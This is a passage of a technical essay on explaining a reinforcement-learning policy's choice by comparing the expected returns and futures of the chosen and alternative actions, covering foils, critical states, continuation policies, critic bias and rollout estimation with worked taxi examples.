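# Explaining a policy's choice of action by comparing the expected returns and futures of the alternatives

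## What it means to ask why one action was preferred to another

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a program to make a series of decisions. The program acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number that scores the result. Over many attempts it learns to favour the actions that lead to high scores. The rule it learns is usually a neural network, and nobody can work out the reasons for a decision by reading the network's weights. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to supply those reasons by other means. One branch explains a single decision by comparing what would probably follow from the chosen action with what would probably follow from an alternative.

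Suppose a trained program is driving a taxi with a nearly empty tank. A passenger is waiting a few streets away, and a petrol station lies in the other direction. The taxi heads for the passenger, and its operator asks why it did not fill up first. A good answer has to cover both the trip to the passenger and the trip to the petrol station, which the taxi did not make.

### Return, action value and advantage

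The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. At each step the program is in a state s (for the taxi: its position, its fuel, where the passenger is) and takes an action a. The next state depends only on the current state and action, often with some chance involved. Each step also brings a reward, which is a number that the designer has attached to what happened. The policy, written π, gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

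G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a fare of 20 that arrives two steps from now counts as 16.2.

Because of chance, the same action can bring different returns on different occasions, so comparisons use the expected return. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the two standard definitions. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s when the policy makes every decision. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return when the program takes action a in state s and the policy makes every decision after that. The quantity that answers the operator is the return difference between the chosen action a₁ and the alternative a₂:

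Q(s,a₁) − Q(s,a₂)

Only the first action differs between the two terms. The policy that acts afterwards, the continuation policy, is the same in both.

Some invented numbers for the taxi show how this works. Every step before the last costs 1. Delivering the passenger earns 20 and ends the run. If the taxi goes straight for the passenger, it delivers on the third step nine times in ten; the tenth time it runs dry on that step, which costs 20 and also ends the run. If it goes to the station first, it always delivers, but only on the fifth step. With γ = 0.9:

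Q(s, passenger) = −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20) = 11.06

Q(s, station) = −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.73 + 0.656 × 20 = 9.68

The return difference is 1.38 in favour of the passenger.

Training algorithms mostly work with a related quantity, the advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). It measures an action against the policy's own average in that state. The link between the two is short. Draw a reference action b from the policy itself and average the return difference over the draws:

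Σ_b π(b|s) [Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)] = Q(s,a) − Σ_b π(b|s) Q(s,b) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = A(s,a)

The first step holds because the probabilities sum to one, and the second holds because the state value is the average of the action values under the policy's probabilities. If the taxi's policy heads for the passenger 80% of the time and for the station 20% of the time, V(s) is 10.78 and the advantage of heading for the passenger is 0.28. Averaging the differences in action value gives the same figure, 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1.38 ≈ 0.28.

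That calculation also shows why the advantage is a poor answer to someone who asks about a specific alternative. If a policy heads for the passenger 99% of the time, that action's advantage is only 0.014, even though both trips have the same expected returns as before. The advantage is small because the average it is measured against gives 99% of its weight to that same action. Some papers also use "advantage" for a noisier quantity. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the return of one actual run minus the state value. Averaged over many runs that begin with the same action in the same state, this comes to A(s,a).

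The chosen action can have a lower expected return than the alternative. Policies that choose partly at random sometimes take the worse action, and badly trained ones do so regularly. In those cases, it is false to say that the policy chose the action because its expected return was higher.

### Why the question needs an alternative

The taxi's operator said what the taxi should have done instead. People often leave the alternative unstated, even though they have one in mind. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of ideas from philosophy and psychology for people who build explanation systems, uses the example of asking why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

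The psychologist Denis Hilton holds in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation* (1991) that every why-question contains an unspoken "rather than". People compare what happened with something that did not, pick out the factor that differs, and treat everything else as background. In this literature, what happened is called the fact, and what it is contrasted with is called the foil. For a policy, the fact is the chosen action and the foil is the alternative action.

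In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton argues that explaining why one thing happened rather than another requires citing a cause that has no counterpart for the alternative. One of his examples is the philosopher David Lewis's decision to go to Monash University rather than to Oxford in 1979. Having good friends at Monash was among the causes of Lewis's going, but it does not explain why he went there rather than to Oxford, because he had good friends at Oxford too. The invitation from Monash does explain it, provided that Oxford did not invite him.

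Subtracting one action value from another similarly removes what the two actions have in common. In the taxi example, both trips cost 1 on each of the first two steps, so those costs cancel. Both can also end in a fare of 20, so the size of the fare does little to explain why one trip was preferred to the other. The remaining difference is that the direct trip earns the fare two steps sooner but carries a one-in-ten risk of an empty tank. If the alternative were, for example, parking and waiting, the fare would explain most of the preference.

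Asking why one thing happened rather than another also has a practical benefit. Lipton imagines a car owner who is told every cause of the black smoke coming from the car. Many of those causes also make the car run, so removing one might wreck the engine. An explanation of why the car smokes rather than running normally is shorter and much more likely to help with the repair. People who debug policies are in roughly the same position as the owner.

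Not everyone agrees that all explanation works like this. Miller reports the view of Van Bouwel and Weber that some questions ask about a plain fact and have no implicit foil, typically when the asker is curious about how something fits into the world. Yafeng Shan reviews the wider debate in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, including the position that it is merely a linguistic dispute. The disagreement hardly matters here, because a policy assigns probabilities to a set of available actions, so the alternatives to any decision are already known. The difficulty is picking the one the asker cares about.

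Miller distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. A justification gives grounds for thinking the decision good, and need not describe how the system reached it. A difference in expected return between two actions is primarily a justification, with the reward as the standard. Some programs compute a value for each action and choose the action with the largest. For these programs, the comparison is also how the choice is made, as long as it uses the program's own values. For a network that outputs action probabilities directly, it takes separate evidence to show that the choice is made by such a comparison.

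### From course advice to deep networks

The first systems to explain Markov decision processes dealt with models that people had written by hand or estimated from records. In *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues (2008) aimed to help power-plant operators, who must absorb a great deal of information in an emergency. The group's method finds the variable that the recommended action affects most and reports it in a ready-made sentence.

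Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, reasoned that an optimal policy picks the action with the highest expected return, so explaining the choice means explaining why that return is the highest. They wrote the return as a sum over situations, where each term is the expected discounted number of visits to a situation times its reward. Each term can fill a template: this action is likely to take you to situation X about N times, more often than any other action would.

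A sentence of this kind can be true of a bad action, because an inferior action may be the most likely to lead to one attractive outcome. Khan and colleagues therefore kept adding terms, starting with the most significant, and assumed the worst possible reward for every term left out. They stopped once the total, even under that assumption, exceeded the action value of every alternative. The result is the smallest set of sentences that proves the recommended action optimal. In a model with 117.4 million states that advised students at the University of Waterloo on elective courses, one sentence was enough in 134 of the states tested and two in the other 48.

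They then showed explanations to 37 students. In 26 of 111 cases the student at first disagreed with the recommendation, and in 9 of those the explanation changed the student's mind. Students also kept asking, unprompted, why action a was better than action b, especially when they preferred b. The researchers extended the system to fill in the same sentences for the student's own choice, so that the two could be compared.

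Khan and colleagues valued a rival action by having the program take it in the current state and follow the optimal policy in every other state. They equated the result with the action value. Their formula, as written, has the program repeat the rival action whenever it returns to that state, whereas an action value assumes a single departure from the policy. The two values are equal when the state cannot recur, as in a student's progress through a degree. Otherwise they can differ, so it is worth checking which one a method computes.

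All of this relied on a known transition model and on variables with meaningful names. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to represent the policy or to replace the table of action values, often has neither. Researchers at first borrowed tools made for image classifiers. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) objected that such tools identify what in the current surroundings drives an action but not what the action is supposed to achieve. Contrastive methods had their own category by the time of Gajcin and Dusparic's *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Some of these methods contrast the outcomes of two actions, and others contrast the objectives each action serves.

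More recent work has tried to let people ask in ordinary language. *TalkToAgent* (2025) lets users ask why a controller did not take action b at time t. A language model turns the request into a runnable policy, a simulator runs it forward, and the user can compare its rewards with those of the original. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, apply the same idea outside reinforcement learning, to a program that schedules nurses under explicit rules. Their system works out what would have happened without a given assignment and identifies the rule the alternative would have broken.

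Rachum and colleagues think the field may focus too much on single decisions. They describe a music service that plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of queries. The song is a fine choice on any one occasion, with nothing to explain, but playing it so often is odd. Their point seems right, and it means that comparing two actions in one state can't explain a habit, because that requires asking about many states at once.

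### Two questions that sound alike

The operator might have asked which facts about the situation made the taxi go for the passenger. Saliency maps answer that question by marking the parts of the input that contributed most to the output. Here they might highlight the passenger's position and the fuel gauge. *DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. It masks words in a prompt, measures how much the model's probability of giving a fixed response changes, and divides that change among the words as positive or negative contributions. Such an answer can be entirely correct without including anything about what happens next. For example, the map could highlight the fuel gauge whether the taxi expects to have enough fuel or has learned to ignore the risk of running out.

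Or the operator might have asked how the situation would have to differ for the taxi to choose the station. Gajcin and Dusparic describe this as the standard counterfactual explanation, adopted from classifiers, which finds the smallest change to the input that changes the output. Their example is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to alter in the application. For the taxi, the answer might be "with a litre less in the tank, it would have refuelled".

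*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) tests four methods of this type on a policy that moves hire bikes among five simulated docking stations. All four found an altered state for 99% of the 100 decisions examined. But one method produced states that met basic conditions only 82% of the time. One such condition is that no station holds more bikes than it has room for.

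Lipton's essay helps separate this question from the operator's original one. In a forward counterfactual, we change something and ask what would have happened later. In a backward one, we suppose a different result and ask what would have been different earlier. "What if the taxi had gone to the station?" runs forward from the action to its consequences, while "What would have made it go to the station?" runs backward from the action to the state. Lipton argues that backward questions tend to be much vaguer, since a great many different pasts could have led to the same result. Methods for altered states therefore have to look for a small change or a reachable state, because otherwise almost anything would count as an answer.

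The terminology is inconsistent. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that people often conflate contrastive and counterfactual explanations, and even careful authors mix the two. Gajcin and colleagues introduce their bike-sharing work with a walking robot that turned left because it would have fallen into a hole if it had gone straight. That explanation concerns an alternative action in an unchanged state, but their four methods produce altered states. Because the labels are unreliable, it is better to choose a method by checking what it holds fixed.

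### What one number leaves out

If the operator asks the right question and receives the exact answer, a return difference of 1.38, the same answer would also be correct in a second town where the taxi has a full tank. There, a nearby passenger pays 16, and the taxi is certain to deliver that passenger on the third step. Another passenger, beyond the petrol station, pays 20 and takes until the fifth step. The costs and the discount factor are as before. Choosing the nearby passenger is worth −1.9 + 0.81 × 16 = 11.06, and choosing the distant one is worth 9.68. Both action values match those of the first town.

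In the first town, though, the taxi's choice has a one-in-ten chance of leaving it stranded with an empty tank. In the second, the taxi gives up a larger fare for a quicker one, and nothing can go wrong. An operator might approve of the second choice but want to retrain the policy that made the first. Yau and colleagues call the action value a bottleneck because it keeps how good an action is but discards how that value came about. To decide whether to retrain, the operator needs to know the chance of running out of fuel, which can't be recovered from the difference in returns, however precisely it is estimated.

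## Choosing the decision and the alternative to compare

The taxi's operator asked about one decision and named the alternative, which is the easy case. Other people have thousands of recorded decisions and want to know which ones to examine, or they ask why the taxi turned left without naming an alternative. Whoever builds the explanation then has to choose the decision and the alternative, and decide how the program acts after taking the alternative. The builder makes these choices before estimating any returns, and they can reverse the answer.

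### Which decision to explain

If nobody has asked about a particular decision, the usual approach is to score every recorded state by how much the choice of action matters there, then explain the decisions in the highest-scoring states. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, give the example of a self-driving car. On an empty highway, it hardly matters whether the car speeds up slightly or drifts a little to one side. But if the vehicle in front brakes hard, the car has to slow down at once, so that state is critical.

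Most scores measure how far apart the action values are, but they do it differently. Huang and colleagues subtract the average action value from the best one. F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, describe the classic score as the best minus the worst. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, give a version that subtracts the second-best. Suppose that three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and 0 in one state, and 10, 7 and 6.8 in another:

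| Score | Values 10, 9.9, 0 | Values 10, 7, 6.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 10 | 3.2 |
| Best minus average | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Best minus second-best | 0.1 | 3 |

The first state ranks higher in the top two rows because one of its actions is disastrous, while the second ranks higher in the bottom row because one of its actions is clearly better than the rest. Someone checking that a policy avoids accidents needs the first state, and someone trying to learn the policy's preferences will get more from the second.

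Huang and colleagues also tried scoring states by the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions and can be computed without action values. They treated low entropy as a sign that the choice matters, but found action values more reliable. They trained their policies for randomness as well as return, and such a policy can raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the environment. A policy trained for return alone may be nearly deterministic everywhere, which would make every state look critical.

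F and colleagues compute a score by multiplying the gap in action values by an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. They used it to rank runs of LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, collected throughout training. The top five runs had an average reward of 207, against 117 when they ranked by the gap alone. But their estimate of closeness is a state value, so runs that are going well naturally score higher. The result is therefore good evidence that the score can be used to find successful runs, but weaker evidence that it can be used to find the decisions most in need of explanation.

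Scores based on a single state have another weakness. Amitai and Amir point out that two programs can each rate the other's action as poor, go separate ways, and meet again a few steps later with almost nothing changed. Overtaking a car on the left instead of the right is an example. They therefore let both paths run for k steps and compare the values of the states at the end:

importance = |V(s_k) − V(s′_k)|

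Here s_k is the state reached after one action and s′_k the state reached after the other. This score leaves out whatever the program earned on the way. The full return difference has two parts:

Q(s,a₁) − Q(s,a₂) = E[difference in discounted rewards over the first k steps] + γᵏ E[V(s_k) − V(s′_k)]

In the taxi example, the direct trip is over after three steps, so its remaining value is 0. The trip through the petrol station still has a fare to come two steps later, so its remaining value is −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17. The score is 17, with the station trip having the higher remaining value, even though the direct trip's expected return is 1.38 higher. The score is more reliable in tasks like highway driving, where rewards arrive steadily and a run rarely ends within k steps.

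All of these scores also favour dramatic situations. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, tried sampling states at random from recorded runs as well. A random sample gives a fairer picture of typical behaviour but includes many decisions where little was at stake.

### Which alternative to compare

An alternative the user names should normally take priority, because it is the one they want to know about. When the user just asks "why?", someone has to guess which alternative they have in mind.

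Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, studied how people infer which alternative a questioner has in mind. Their 200 participants read 15 short scenarios, each with three possible alternatives. One group chose the alternative they thought the questioner had in mind. Other groups judged what would happen next, what was most similar to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened predicted the first group's choices best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for prior expectation. So an explanation system should probably not assume that users have in mind the action they would have predicted beforehand.

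The same study gave the task to four language models. Llama-3.1-70B matched people's most common choice in 12 of the 15 scenarios, and GPT-5.2 matched it in 10. The weakest model matched it in 5, the number expected from random guessing among three options. A system that uses a language model to infer the alternative should tell the user which one it assumed.

When there is no user to ask, the common default is to compare the chosen action with the policy's second-best action. Amitai and colleagues do this because they assume the second-best action is the most likely alternative and often the most informative one for non-experts. The comparison shows how close the decision was. But the second-best action may be nearly identical to the chosen one, in which case the comparison doesn't show the danger that both avoid. A comparison with the worst action does show that danger. However, almost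 any action looks sensible next to one like driving into a wall, so this comparison makes a mediocre policy look as good as a better one.

The alternative can also come from a second policy. Amitai and Amir run one policy and check at every state which action another would choose. Whenever the choices differ, the second policy acts for a few steps before the run returns to the state where they disagreed. If the second policy fails at the task, the comparison can reveal a decision that separates success from failure. The comparison can also mislead, because failure often takes several bad actions in a row. If a competent policy takes over after the first bad action, it may recover and make that action look harmless.

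Brindise, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *What are my options?*, look for alternatives that are good. They divide the map into corridors, which are chains of adjacent regions, and train a separate policy for each. During this training, leaving the corridor ends the run with no further reward. Reaching the far end pays the full value that the optimal policy would obtain from there. In actual use, the optimal policy takes over once the program leaves the corridor or completes it. The method keeps a plan only if

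V^π(s) / V*(s) ≥ ε

where V^π is the plan's value, V* is the optimal value and ε is a threshold that the user sets. Rewards cannot be negative in this setting, so a plan's real expected return is never lower than the value calculated in training.

They tested the method on Frozen Lake, an icy grid with holes, where one move in ten slips sideways. With ε at 0.99 they found one corridor, and lowering it to 0.90 added a second. The program safely reached the end of the first corridor in 48.6% of runs and the end of the second in 72.6%. The second corridor stops short of the goal, so its higher figure doesn't mean it is the safer route. The method shows how much freedom the program had. For example, a vehicle on a cliff edge may have no other plan that is nearly as good. The method can't explain why the program avoided a tempting but bad shortcut, because the threshold removes bad plans.

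Sometimes the alternative the user proposes is bad in the current state. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) argues that knowing what the user wanted is then not enough, and adds a prediction of what the state would have had to be for the program to choose that action. This prediction addresses the altered-state question from the previous section and supplements the comparison of the two outcomes.

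### When the alternative is a different amount

An insulin pump chooses a dose from a continuous range, so it has no useful second-best action to compare. A very slightly different dose is always nearly as good as the best one. The natural alternative is a noticeably larger or smaller dose, which raises the problem of how large the change should be.

Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest change to a whole sequence of actions that would have brought a higher return. They measure the change relative to the original actions:

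D = Σ |a_t − a′_t| / (|a_t| + δ)

The small constant δ prevents division by zero. Under this measure, doubling a small dose counts about as much as doubling a large one. A new policy is then trained on the usual reward minus a penalty proportional to D, applied at the end of each run.

In the main example, a simulated diabetes patient receives a dose every three minutes for an hour, and reward depends on keeping blood glucose in the target range. The recorded doses gave a return of 12.8. The method found a sequence with a return of 13.7 and D = 1.13, an average change of roughly 6% per dose. The new sequence also met the requirement to inject 0.03 units whenever glucose fell below 100 mg/dL.

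On a spacecraft-landing task, the method found a better sequence for 81% of the test runs, compared with 61% for rerunning the original policy. Only one of several attempts had to be better to count as a success, so luck may account for part of both figures. The method searches only for improvements, so it is useful for finding mistakes but can't show a doctor why a good dose was good. Comparing the dose with fixed changes in both directions, such as 20% more and 20% less, would be more informative for that purpose.

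Dong and colleagues note that a burst of thrust changes the spacecraft's speed immediately and its effect soon fades, whereas insulin takes effect after a delay and keeps acting for a long time. Although changing a single burst of thrust is not enough to produce a visibly different future, changing a single insulin dose may therefore be enough.

### What happens after the first action

Suppose the taxi now has a passenger on board and can reach the destination in four steps by the main road or in three by back streets. As before, each step before the last costs 1, delivery earns 20 and γ is 0.9. The policy always uses the main road. If someone forces it into the back streets, it turns round at the first corner and needs six steps in all. The expected returns are:

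- main road: −2.71 + 0.729 × 20 = 11.87
- back streets, then the original policy resumes: −4.10 + 0.590 × 20 = 7.71
- back streets all the way: −1.90 + 0.81 × 20 = 14.30

When the original policy resumes, the main road's return is 4.16 higher than that of the back streets. This is the return difference defined earlier, and it is correct for this policy, because a taxi that is going to turn round shouldn't enter the back streets. When the taxi instead keeps to the back streets, their return is 2.43 higher than the main road's, so the policy has learned an inferior route. An operator who sees only the first comparison would conclude that the taxi is driving well.

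Any policy that falls short of the optimum has at least one state where changing a single action would raise the expected return, so in principle single changes are enough to expose a bad policy. But that state may come later in the route, where nobody thought to compare the actions. Comparing whole strategies avoids this problem, although it no longer isolates the effect of the first action, since the gap of 2.43 reflects the entire route.

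There are several ways to define an alternative strategy that lasts beyond one action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison* (Lee, 2022) switches permanently to a baseline policy and ranks states by how much the switch changes later reward. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) builds a policy that favours the user's suggested course near the starting state and gradually reverts to the original. Rachum and colleagues start from a result, such as a lower collision rate, and search for the policy that achieves it with the smallest change from the original. If several equally small changes achieve the result, different searches can give different answers.

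### Futures that rejoin

Letting the original policy resume after the forced action can make the two futures almost identical. Amitai and colleagues had this problem while building COViz, a tool that shows the two futures side by side. They first selected states with a large gap in action values, but their simulated cars had a strong incentive to return to the original path after the one forced action, and did so at once. The effect depends on the task, since some detours can't be undone.

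The decision may look unimportant in those videos because it was, or because the policy took one step of a different strategy that would have mattered a great deal and then abandoned it. If both paths reach the same state at the same step, everything after that point cancels in the formula for the return difference, so the whole difference must come from the detour. A large estimated difference when the detour loses little reward suggests that the critic, the learned estimator of values, is wrong.

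One remedy, used in Amitai and colleagues' main study, is to select states by the value difference after k steps. This avoids showing pairs of futures that rejoin, but it doesn't help a user who asks about a state where they do. For such cases, Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of alternative actions. The sequence shouldn't be too long, because a program that has to repeat an action long after it has stopped making sense will do badly for reasons unrelated to the first decision.

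### Turning a user's question into an alternative

*TalkToAgent*, the question-answering system from the previous section, can set up many of these comparisons. Its developers tested it on a controller for four connected water tanks, where two pumps have to keep the lower tanks at target levels. One language model interprets the question and selects a tool, and another explains the resulting graphs. Three more write, check and debug code when the question requires it. The system offers three types of alternative:

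- An action-based alternative fixes an action for a period, such as setting pump 1 to 2.5 volts. In the published example the change lasts 200 seconds, or ten control steps, and then the original policy resumes.
- A behaviour-based alternative translates a word such as "conservative" or "aggressive" into a number α that rescales the controller's movements. The new action is a′_t = a′_{t−1} + α(a_t − a′_{t−1}). With α = 0.3, a jump from 2 to 4 volts becomes a climb through 2.6 and 3.02. Values above 1 exaggerate movements instead.
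- A policy-based alternative replaces the controller with a new one, such as a simple on-off rule, which a language model writes as code.

In one test, a user asked for the opposite behaviour while the level in one tank was initially moving away from its target. In simulation, this reduced the problem in that tank but worsened it in the other, and control was worse overall. The comparison was useful because the user could easily have missed this trade-off.

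The developers wrote 90 questions to test whether the system chose the right type of explanation. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 97.5% of the time when its instructions included a few examples and 96.6% without them. The smallest model tested, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. Most errors involved behaviour-based questions such as a request to "keep the same action", which arguably fits more than one type. GPT-4.1 also extracted the details of each request, such as the times and the value of α, without error.

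Writing new policies was harder. The developers tried ten requests in seven separate trials, allowing up to ten attempts at each. The debugging model reduced the number of attempts and failures, while without it the system often repeated the same error. The developers wrote the test questions for a single simulated plant, and the tests measure whether the system runs the comparison the user requested, not whether that comparison is revealing. The user still has to specify the alternative, though the developers suggest that a later version could work backwards from an outcome the user wants.

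## Estimating the difference in expected return

Once the decision, the alternative and the continuation policy are fixed, the return difference is a definite number. You can calculate it for a small problem if you have a complete model, or take it from a Q-learning agent's own estimates. For most other policies, you can either train a critic or run rollouts from a saved simulator state. These methods differ in bias and variance. Bias is error that remains however many samples you average, while variance makes the estimate change from one attempt to the next and shrinks with averaging.

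### Exact calculation

The taxi's action values came from adding up every possible run by hand. Dynamic programming does the same for larger problems, one step at a time. It relies on the Bellman equation, which Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, write as follows for a policy that always takes the same action in a given state:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[Q(s′, π(s′))]

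Here R(s,a) is the reward for the action and s′ is the next state. The calculation starts with a guess for every state and action, computes the right-hand side, replaces the guesses with the results and repeats. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls below a hundredth of its original size after 44 passes.

This method uses no sampling, so its estimates have no variance, and their only bias comes from errors in the model. But it requires the probability of every transition and a table entry for every state and action, which is infeasible for a policy that acts on camera images.

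The best-known version, value iteration, uses the highest action value in the next state instead of the value of the policy's own action, so it assumes that the program acts optimally after the first step. Value iteration would favour the back streets for the taxi that turns round whenever someone forces it into them, even though this taxi does worse there.

### Reading a Q-learning agent's own values

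Q-learning doesn't need a model. After each step, it moves its estimate of Q(s,a) towards a target:

r + γ max_b Q(s′,b)

A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates the expected return of each action using a neural network with one output per action. Subtracting one output from another gives the estimated difference and takes almost no computation. The estimates assume that the agent takes the highest-valued action at every later step.

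The maximum in the target biases the estimate upward. Suppose ten actions in some state are all worth 0, and their estimates have independent standard normal errors. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.54 on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that estimation errors of any kind can cause this bias, whether they come from chance in the environment or from the network's limitations. Q-learning then carries the inflated value back to earlier states. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, compared DQN's predicted returns with the returns it achieved in 57 Atari games and found that the predictions were too high in every game.

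The error cancels in the subtraction only if both action values are inflated equally. Suppose the chosen action leads to a frequently visited state with accurate estimates, while the alternative leads to a rarely visited state like the one just described. With γ = 0.9, the alternative's value is then about 1.38 too high, which is as large as the taxi's entire return difference.

Double Q-learning reduces overestimation by using one set of estimates to select the next action and another to value it. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the usual neural-network version, Double DQN, as only a partial remedy. *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) notes that the original method underestimates.

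### Why small differences are hard to learn

The action gap is the difference between the best and second-best action values in a state, and it is often tiny. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives the example of a Double DQN agent trained on the Atari game Seaquest, where the average state value was about 15 and the average action gap about 0.04. With a gap that small, an error of 0.3% in one action value is enough to reverse the order of the two actions.

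One reason is that each action lasts only a fraction of a second before the policy can correct it. In *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024) show that as the duration h of an action gets shorter, the gap in expected return shrinks in proportion to h, but the distance between the two distributions of returns can shrink as slowly as the square root of h. If a controller makes decisions 100 times as often, the gap in expected return becomes about 100 times smaller, while the distributions may move only 10 times closer. Holding the alternative action for longer, as *TalkToAgent* did with its pump voltage, usually gives a larger difference to measure, but it answers the slightly different question of what happens if the action is held that long.

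Bellemare and colleagues changed the learning rule to widen the gap. One of their rules, a form of advantage learning, subtracts an extra amount from each new estimate:

α[V(s) − Q(s,a)]

Here V(s) is the highest estimate in the state and α is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The rule leaves the best action's value unchanged and lowers every other action's value until its gap from the best is 1/(1 − α) times the true gap. With α = 0.9, a true gap of 0.04 becomes 0.4. The rule beat DQN on 37 of 60 Atari games and did worse on one. But subtracting the outputs of a network trained this way with α = 0.9 gives a difference ten times too large. Multiplying the difference by 1 − α recovers the true gap when the values are exact, but only approximately when a neural network has learned them.

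Dueling networks take another approach. They have separate outputs for the value that all actions in a state share and for each action's deviation from it. When *An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference Methods That Learn State Values* (2025) compared this design with DQN on five small games, neither was clearly better. Nagarajan and colleagues made a simpler change, adding a final layer that raises every output by a multiple of the outputs' average:

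q_i = z_i + k × mean(z)

The shared part of the values can then change quickly, while the differences pass through the layer unchanged, since q_i − q_j = z_i − z_j. Compared with DQN, the layer reduced overestimation in every game and widened the gap relative to the average action value in the large majority of them. The network still learns ordinary action values, so subtracting its outputs still estimates the difference in expected return. However, the experiments measured only the size of the gaps, and a wider gap isn't necessarily more accurate.

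When two actions have nearly equal expected returns, choosing the worse one loses very little return. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) discusses conditions on the gaps between actions' values under which this loss shrinks faster than the error in the values. The faster rate doesn't apply to an explanation, because the explanation reports the gap itself.

### Training a critic for a policy that has none

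Many policies don't include action values. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training method, adjusts the policy's probabilities directly. As *EVPO* (2026) describes for language models, PPO's critic learns a state value, which serves as a baseline for the return of the response the model gave. The critic has no output for an action the policy didn't take.

With a simulator that can run a single step, one workaround is to try each action and average r + γV(s′), but this may rank the actions badly even when the critic predicts returns well. *VinePPO* (2024) used PPO to train a language model to solve maths problems. The critics explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, which normally counts as good. The paper then sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a solution and used 256 rollouts per step to find the best one. For most of training, the critics picked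 the best step about as often as random guessing would.

The other option is to train an action-value critic after the policy is finished. The policy stays fixed while it generates runs, and the critic learns from this target:

r + γ Σ_b π(b|s′) Q(s′,b)

Replacing the maximum over next-action values in the critic's target with their average under the policy removes the overestimation caused by the maximum. The critic then estimates the return from taking an action and following the trained policy afterwards. This describes the consequences of the policy's choices, but not how the policy makes them.

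If the policy takes the alternative action only once in a thousand visits to a state, the critic has little data on that action, and its value estimate is mostly extrapolated from other states. Occasionally forcing a random action while collecting the runs, then letting the policy continue, provides the missing examples.

In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) tested critics of this general type against direct measurement. Eight simulated ground crews and aircraft fight a spreading fire, each choosing among 20 actions. The simulator can return to any moment and replay it with a different action. The critics estimated the team's return for each action, and Moghaddasi converted these estimates into advantages.

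The four critics predicted returns well, with R² between 0.91 and 0.95. But when Moghaddasi replayed each action 16 times to the end of the episode, the critics' advantages were 9 to 16 times too large. With 64 replays, at earlier moments in the fires, they were 20 to 42 times too large, because noise in the replays inflates the measured advantages and more replays reduce that noise. In 19 to 47 of each critic's 64 test cases, all 20 actions produced the same return in every replay, yet the critic rated some above others. Predicting no difference between actions in every case would have been more accurate than any of the four critics.

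A critic can predict returns well and still get the differences between actions wrong. Suppose that expected returns vary between states with a standard deviation of 20, and that two equally common actions always differ by 2. The states then contribute a variance of 400 and the actions a variance of 1, so a critic that ignores the action still explains 400/401 of the variance, or 99.8%.

The critics in Moghaddasi's study had to separate the contributions of eight agents that share one reward, which is harder than judging a single agent, so critics in other settings may make smaller errors. Even so, it is better to check a critic's estimated differences in expected return against rollouts in a sample of states than to trust them because the critic has a high R².

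### Rollouts from a saved state

If a simulator can save and restore its state, running many trials of each action gives a direct estimate of the difference in expected return. Each trial restores the saved state, forces one of the two actions, lets the continuation policy act until the run ends, and records the return. The estimate is the difference between the two actions' average returns.

If the simulated runs go to the end, the only bias comes from differences between the simulator and the real world. Stopping after H steps omits the remaining difference in return, multiplied by γᴴ. Adding a critic's value at that point estimates the omitted part but reintroduces the critic's bias, also multiplied by γᴴ.

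*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) applies the idea to programs that write software by branching from a saved copy of their working environment. It compares the chosen action with the average of the other actions the policy might have taken. Unlike the advantage, this comparison gives the full difference of 1.38 for the taxi even if the policy heads for the passenger 99% of the time.

The drawback of rollouts is their variance. Suppose that the true difference is 2 and that returns have a standard deviation of 10 for either action. With n independent rollouts per action, the standard error of the estimated difference is:

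SE = √(10²/n + 10²/n) = 10√(2/n)

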